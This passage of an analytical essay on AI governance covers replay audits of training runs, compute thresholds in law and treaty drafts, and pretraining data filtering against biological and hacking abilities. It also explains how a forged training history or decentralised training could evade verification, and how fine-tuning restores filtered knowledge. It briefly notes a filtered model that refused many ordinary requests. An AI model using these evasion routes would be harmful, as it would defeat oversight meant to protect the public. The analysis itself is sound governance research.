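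The figures also measure different things. Xia and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, while Gensyn trained a whole model from scratch. The table leaves out the Verifier's work, which is almost none for Liu and Sharma and at least a full training run for Srivastava and colleagues. Better engineering may remove some of Open-1B's slowdown. Its chips ran at about 5 percent of their theoretical speed, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all the hashing time by moving that work onto the GPUs.

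A regulator may find it cheaper to buy the same chips as the Prover than to demand results that match on any hardware. Shavit's proposed neutral computing cluster could contain a few machines of each type in use. Rival states that rely on different chip makers would find this harder, because each would have to trust, or at least closely examine, hardware that the other supplied.

### What an exact match leaves open

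Donaghy and colleagues write that Open-1B's final hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". Auditors who reproduce every step prove that the declared data, code and starting weights lead to the published model. Concluding that Gensyn really trained it this way also requires trajectory uniqueness.

Exact matching makes a false training history harder to construct, because it must lead to exactly the same weights. But some forgeries would still pass, such as code that ignores the gradients and copies in finished weights. Baker and colleagues warn about this trick, which gives the same result every time.

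Open-1B also lacks the protection of a seed derived from the data. Its seed is 42, and the order of its documents does not depend on their text, so a forger could edit one document without changing the order of the others. This matters little for Open-1B because its data come from four public datasets, and anyone can check the training data against the originals. Outsiders could not make that check if a company trained on private data.

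A replay also cannot reveal runs that the Prover did not declare. Shavit would inspect chips to find those. In an earlier attempt at Open-1B, Gensyn saw the gradients begin to grow after about 116 billion tokens and changed the model's design as a result. Gensyn disclosed this, but an auditor could not have discovered it from the hashes of the final run.

Xia and colleagues state that a successful result in their audits shows that the checked intervals agree with the sealed records, but not whether the rest of the history is correct or how much computing the contractor used. Liu and Sharma likewise do not cover earlier training hidden in the starting weights, and leave the Verifier to inspect those weights.

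### From these results to frontier training

Open-1B is small by current standards. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, around 1/2,600 of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A fivefold slowdown would turn a three-month run into a 15-month run, or require about five times as many chips to finish on time. Few developers would accept this voluntarily, so a rule requiring matches on any hardware would probably need much faster software first.

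Communication between chips may become a larger part of the overhead as runs grow. To keep the order of additions fixed, Open-1B's machines exchange a full set of gradients in several rounds. With two machines, this took 13 percent longer than the standard method. With six, it took 3.5 times as long, partly because the fixed-order method works best when the number of machines is a power of two. A cluster of 1,024 machines would need ten rounds.

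Exact matching also makes no allowance for hardware faults. If one chip among tens of thousands occasionally miscalculates without reporting an error, an honest transcript will fail at that step. The Verifier would need a procedure for such cases that doesn't let a dishonest Prover blame other mismatches on hardware faults.

Research on the remaining hardware differences is moving quickly. The 2025 tests of *Verde* still required 32-bit numbers, but *CertiSum* (2026) describes bitwise-identical training using only 4 bits per number, across platforms and across different ways of dividing the work among chips. Formats this small appeal to developers because they save memory and time.

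Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because it usually involves two programs, one that generates the model's attempts and another that calculates the updates. *Detent* (2026) notes that the two programs compute different probabilities for the same tokens. The generating program may also give different results for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, showed in 2025 that the order of additions changes with the number of requests that a server processes together. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company fixed the order and got identical answers 1,000 times in a row from a model with 8 billion weights, but the first version of the fix reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent.

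Developers have their own reason to solve this problem, because when the two programs disagree, the model in effect learns from attempts that are not quite its own. *Detent* lists four systems that make the programs agree exactly, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) extends this to programs that divide the model among their chips in different ways. People working on verification could use this work without having to fund it.

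Exact arithmetic is not enough to make asynchronous reinforcement learning repeatable. Some chips continue to generate attempts with slightly outdated weights while others calculate the next update, so the contents of each batch depend on how quickly each attempt finishes. The Prover would therefore have to log which weights produced each attempt and which batch it entered. If the model searches the web during an attempt, the log must also include the pages it received, because the same search may give different results months later. The Verifier could then repeat every calculation exactly, but it would have to accept the logged timings and web pages as given, and a dishonest Prover could have chosen them to steer the training.

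## Rules triggered by the amount of training compute

The checks described so far are meant to establish how a developer trained a model. A compute threshold depends only on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. If that total exceeds a number set in a law or treaty, certain duties or prohibitions apply. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a regulator can understand it without seeing the data or the weights.

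Rules triggered by training compute depend on two assumptions. The first is that the relationship between compute and capability is stable enough for a fixed threshold to keep indicating a similar level of capability. The second is that a large training run needs a large, visible site. The second assumption matters most for treaties, because states that distrust each other cannot rely on each other's declarations.

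### Thresholds in law and in treaty drafts

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

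The EU's amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. They postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, still apply as planned. When the amendments were proposed, the industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that they failed to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

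California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who develops such a model must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California Assembly analysis, raising this revenue figure was one of the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opposition.

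New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought its scope closer to California's. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

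In October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that in November, Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the proposed cutoff.

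Treaty proposals set ceilings on compute. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to move them to monitored sites. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a higher ceiling of 10²⁷ operations for training, with a separate limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model.

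### Counting the operations

For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens it trains on. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradient takes about four more.

Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly four times the European threshold but well below California's.

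Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and estimates of their training compute should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold, although DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as leading closed models. Mistakenly using the full parameter count would give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, far above the threshold.

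### From compute to loss, and from loss to ability

The scientific case for using compute as a proxy comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for a 2022 paper and fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first number is an estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, the predicted loss is 1.86, and with a hundred times, it is 1.81. A later re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues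 changed several constants but kept the form of the equation.

Developers rely on curves that relate loss to training compute when they plan expensive runs. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

Lawmakers are concerned with what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, which is much harder to predict than its loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small overall improvement can include a large one on a particular task. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps, so gradual progress on single steps can look like a sudden new ability. If a task has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the task in about 4 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in about 74 percent.

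In a 2025 paper, Lourie, Hu and Cho examined published data on how task performance changes with scale. A simple trend fitted the data closely in only 39 percent of cases.

Figures from the leading companies show how far loss and ability can diverge. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

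*Anthropic の研究* (2026), by the Japanese news site oaoage, gives some of the figures from this exchange. AECI is a capability index on which higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | (as above) | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | (as above) | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
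| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Each company measures loss with its own code, so a reader can't compare Anthropic's losses with OpenAI's.

Kaplan has two other objections to a limit based on loss, according to oaoage. A company could change the measured loss by adjusting its training or the format of the test. A cap on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

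### Reinforcement learning, distillation and compute spent at use

For reinforcement learning, a compute threshold has an advantage over a loss limit because a law can include the operations used in that training, as SB 53 does. But reinforcement learning may add only slightly to the total while improving the model's abilities a lot.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 15 trillion tokens, using 100 billion parameters per token, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer then trains the model on its own attempts at a million problems, with 64 attempts per problem and 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so this stage adds about 5 × 10²³ operations, or 6 percent, and the total stays below 10²⁵.

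Some developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than others. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, it presented the model's reinforcement learning as using about as much compute as its pretraining. Even that amount only doubles the total, which is a much smaller change than the tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds.

The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. At roughly the same time, developers began releasing models trained to reason at length and putting more emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't show how much of the acceleration reinforcement learning caused.

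Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a different problem for counting compute. In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it with extensive reinforcement learning.

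The smaller model benefited from all the compute that went into R1, but almost none of that compute would count as part of its own training. The EU AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic data towards the total, but they don't make clear whether the compute used to train the teacher model also counts. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million.

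A model can also perform better after training if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Villalobos and Atkinson at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that using 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could often make up for about ten times less training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations might then match one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ on some tasks, though each answer would cost much more. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a shift towards using more compute per answer would weaken rules based on training compute. Aguirre's limit on operations per second would cover the compute used to produce answers, but the state laws and the EU presumption count only training compute.

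### The falling compute cost of a given ability

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. This is hard to measure over several years because models soon score close to 100 percent on most benchmarks, so no single benchmark can compare old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) solve this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing models and benchmarks on one numerical scale.

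In this method, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model should score 50 percent. Suppose model A took only an old benchmark, model C took only a new one, and model B took both. B's two scores show how much harder the new benchmark is, so researchers can compare A with C. The method does not assume that ability rises with compute or time, so researchers can use the results to study that relationship.

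Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training, California's threshold, would take about 3 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶/6²) two years later. This is less than a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption.

It is uncertain how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. A 2024 study led by Ho found that it halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ two years later, still above the European threshold. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past improvement came from changes that help large models more than small ones, so no single multiplier applies at every scale. Newer models may also do better on benchmarks partly because their developers prepared them for similar questions.

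The gains could also be larger. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders have also overestimated the compute used for other recent models, efficiency has improved more than their figures imply. Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* contains a similar guess, that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress.

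Whether a fixed threshold becomes too low or too high depends on its purpose. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the frontier advances, the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations will become too low for identifying such models, because more and more models far behind the frontier will exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

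A threshold meant to catch every model that could, say, help someone build a biological weapon should fall as models need less training compute to gain that ability. The same 10²⁵ threshold can therefore be too low to single out frontier models and too high to catch all dangerous ones. The text of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers part of this problem in a finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need additional legislation.

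### Which rules would miss recent Claude models

In the same December 2026 article, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a later clarification confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

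The article does not give a figure for each model. The table shows how each rule would apply to an illustrative model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Rule | Compute figure | Effect on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Not a frontier model |
| RAISE Act (text of June 2025) | 10²⁶, plus a cost test | Not covered, unless distilled from a covered model |
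| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10²⁵ | A frontier model |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Permitted |

In California, a company with at least one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations must report incidents, and must publish its safety framework if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The law also requires a separate report when any company releases a new frontier model, but a model below the threshold would not trigger this requirement even if it were the most capable on the market. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

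The disclosure also weakens one of Sacks's objections. If leading models often use less than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than a factor of ten below them, not a factor of 100. However, a fixed threshold will reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

Frontier research is still expensive, even when individual training runs are modest. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A single run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours on an H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. Companies also need chips for experiments, generating data and serving customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

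This suggests that total compute may be a better guide to who can discover new methods than to who can use them afterwards. Once a method is known, another developer can apply it without repeating the failed experiments. BackslashN is pessimistic about international agreements because some plans would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption is false if a fairly small cluster is enough.

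### Whether a large run needs a large site

In ordinary training, all the chips exchange gradients after every step. This requires very fast connections, so developers put the chips close together. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small city.

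According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The assumption that training takes place at a large, visible site is well supported for the largest training runs.

The case for compute-triggered rules is weaker when they target a fixed level of ability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, training a model to a level that took 32,000 chips would take about 900 chips two years later, drawing a little over one megawatt. Many organisations have that many chips. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

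Researchers have also reduced the need to keep the chips in one place. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, in which several groups of chips each train a copy of a model. Every few hundred steps, the groups combine their changes and continue from the result. In the original tests, eight groups matched ordinary training while communicating about 500 times less. In 2025, Charles and colleagues tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the method became more competitive with ordinary training as models grew.

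Open projects have since used such methods over the internet. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect led the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, which a group of volunteers and companies trained across scattered sites, followed in March 2026. Its 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens correspond to about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as for INTELLECT-1. This is about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's.

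Several practical limits explain the gap. Each group normally needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, which is demanding at frontier scale. The copies diverge between exchanges, so adding groups or exchanging updates less often tends to waste some of the training. Even infrequent exchanges involve enormous files, and a slow or unreliable site can delay the others. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because chips can generate attempts separately and send back only the results.

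Large companies have fewer of these difficulties because they can build fast links between their own data centres. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. Such a run remains visible because it involves several large sites, but an inspector who looks at only one would underestimate the run's size.

As training becomes more efficient, a treaty has to lower its compute cap to keep covering the same abilities, but a lower cap applies to smaller runs, which need smaller sites that are harder to detect. Shavit's method for inspecting chips also requires far more inspections to find a small run than a large one. MIRI's draft deals with this by setting its limit on clusters at only 16 H100s, which would bring a very large number of ordinary computing facilities under supervision.

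### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Passing the threshold would trigger a notification, then evaluations and risk assessments, and regulators would use the results to choose safety measures. They also advise updating the threshold and combining it with other measures.

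Training compute has practical advantages over capability tests as a trigger for regulation. A developer has to plan its computing budget in advance, so it can notify a regulator before training begins. Counting operations takes almost no work compared with testing a model for dangerous abilities. Most small companies and university groups cannot afford runs large enough to trigger the rules, so they are exempt without anyone having to assess their models.

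Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments had not justified the thresholds they chose. Hooker pointed out that Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B, released in 2023. By the 6ND estimate, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train and Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, more than five times as many.

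Heim and Koessler's approach answers part of this criticism. If a model exceeds the threshold but is harmless, its developer has lost some time on paperwork and tests. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, because it doesn't get the closer examination that could reveal the danger. In Europe, the Commission's power to designate models individually gives some protection, but only if someone notices the model.

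Hooker's example also shows only that compute is a poor way to rank models from different years. Among models trained at about the same time with similar methods, those trained with more compute are generally more capable, which is why Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy. The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 suggest that this relationship is weaker when developers use different amounts of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but was not the more capable model, although OpenAI has not published the total compute for either.

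In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies based on features such as their total spending on AI research, instead of regulating individual models based on their training compute. This would cover a company like Anthropic even if it spent little on any single training run, but it would still miss a small developer that later reached the same abilities by copying known methods.

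Lawmakers in California have begun to look beyond the compute figure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the main choices in implementing the law. In November 2026, the state recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing at every stage of training and deployment. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also proposes letting the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, a danger that could not be detected from the size of a single training run.

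## Removing dangerous material from the training data

The sixth proposal aims to make models less dangerous by having developers remove material about weapons or cyberattacks from the data before training. It appeals most to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen users' questions and block some answers, but once the weights are public, users can remove these safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

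A model that never learned how bombs are built can give little help with building one, even if it answers every request, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most leading companies already do some basic filtering for safety, and cites documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But the study behind EleutherAI's post, also called *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had judged the result.

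The proposal assumes that a model will lack an ability if it never trains on the material that teaches it. This holds only if the model cannot work out the missing material from general knowledge and users cannot restore the ability with a little further training.

### Filtering out knowledge about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They filtered the data to keep the models from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons. To measure this safely, they used an existing set of questions about harmless neighbouring topics in biology.

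The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers, and flagged every document containing at least two of them. The strongest version deleted all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. In a test, the list caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. Weaker versions therefore used a second program to read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Even the version that needed the most computation added less than 1 percent to the amount used for training.

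Multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original questions, where random guessing would score 25 percent. After they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, the strongest training-data filter lowered the score from 43 to 35 percent. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filter lowered the score from 36 to 24 percent, about the level of guessing. The average score on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 percent with the filter.

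The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers about the filtered topics for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

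This was still a small attack, taking about 17 hours on two chips and using only 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, but they expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The creators of the questions and papers used in the study reported spending more than $200,000 on their project, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

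Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. On a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

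### Other experiments

Researchers at Anthropic got a weaker effect in a similar experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to score every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents with the highest scores and trained a "medium" model, whose size they did not give, on the rest. It scored 30.8 percent on questions about these subjects, compared with 33.7 percent for the model trained on unfiltered data. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. General abilities did not decline significantly. Chen and colleagues left tests of fine-tuning and prompting attacks to future work.

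Another result from Chen and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on its output. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in a test used a larger language model, which needed too much compute to run on all the data. When the team used it as a second stage after a less compute-intensive classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real training documents differed from the artificial ones in the classifier test.

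Rathi and Radford tried a finer filter that removes individual words or short passages and keeps the rest of the document. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, fewer than the models O'Brien and colleagues used.

The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Deleting whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one model's written answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

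Their fine-tuning results are less encouraging for document filters. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after word-level removal as after a leading method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many. But O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and found an advantage of more than tenfold over safeguards added later, so its size may depend heavily on the subject, the model and the attack.

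### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported the effect of removing hacking material from the training of a far larger model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task.

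*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of the model's hacking ability. The company noticed that this ability rose steadily as it increased the amount of later training. It traced the rise to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

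Moonshot then tested whether the model could write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to run an attacker's own code. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Within three attempts, a version trained with the dangerous material left in succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

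Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal prevented 9.5 points of that rise, or about a sixth. Even this figure is uncertain, because the two scores would fit a test with as few as 21 tasks, of which one version solved 19 and the other 17. On such a small test, a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

### Why most of the hacking ability remained

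One explanation is that the filter was incomplete. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so removing data from the later stages did not remove whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the beginning.

Security material is also hard to separate from ordinary programming material. A model can learn something about attacks from fragments such as a bug report or a comment explaining why a program checks its input. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. In their experiments, even a small increase in the filter's error rate made filtering much less effective. If missed material explains most of the remaining ability, a stricter filter applied from the start of pretraining should lower the score much further.

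Another explanation is that hacking skill follows from general programming ability. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with its memory, test an idea and revise it after a failure. A model learns all of this from ordinary debugging. The rise from 33 to 81 percent supports this explanation because Moonshot had removed the security data it found in the later training.

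This is compatible with Moonshot's other results, even though the score on the company's own test of long programming projects rose only from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Small gains in reliability compound over long tasks. If an exploit takes 30 steps, raising the success rate per step from 96.4 to 99.3 percent raises the overall rate from 33 to 81 percent.

The test may also have missed much of what the model lost. According to Maier, the model received the program's source code and a short hint, so it needed less security knowledge than an attacker who had neither. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models likewise did well when the prompt contained the relevant information. A test in which the model had to find the flaw itself might show a larger effect.

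Results from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, suggest that Moonshot's test is fairly easy. The institutes tested K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. K3 never used a flaw to run its own code, while the strongest models succeeded on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, so refusals do not explain the result. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Testing versions of K3.1 Pro trained with and without the security data on harder tasks like these would better measure what the removal achieved.

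These explanations lead to different policies. Developers can improve an incomplete filter, but if the skill comes from general programming, they cannot remove it without making the model worse at programming. Moonshot's comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations. A developer would have to train several copies of a model, filtering different stages more or less strictly, and test each copy with and without hints. This would be very expensive with a model of K3's size, and much smaller models may be too weak to write exploits.

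I find the programming explanation the most plausible for most of the score, because the test supplied many of the facts an attacker would need.

### Facts and skills

The table compares the results on a common scale. The last column shows how much of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing disappeared.

| Experiment | Test | Without filtering | With filtering | Score from guessing | Advantage lost |
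|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% | All |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% | 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons-related science, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Moonshot, reported by Maier | Writing exploits | 90.5% | 81.0% | About 0% | 10% |

The models, filters and subjects differ too much for the table to prove that facts are easier to remove than skills, but there are good reasons to expect it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because a model can learn it only from a small share of the documents. A model that has never seen the date of an obscure treaty cannot deduce it from other historical facts. But a model can learn a skill such as debugging from millions of documents, most of them harmless.

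Software also gives a model immediate feedback. If an exploit fails, the model can read the error message, try again, and so discover what its training left out. A model that guesses at a missing step in a biology experiment needs a laboratory to find out whether it guessed right.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from tendencies such as writing abusive text. Removing abusive text from the training data has sometimes made it easier to prompt models into producing it, possibly because they had not learned to recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering out a subject causes the same problem. They could still train a model to refuse medical questions after word-level filtering, and it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model. The model trained after document-level filtering learned this poorly and also refused many ordinary requests.

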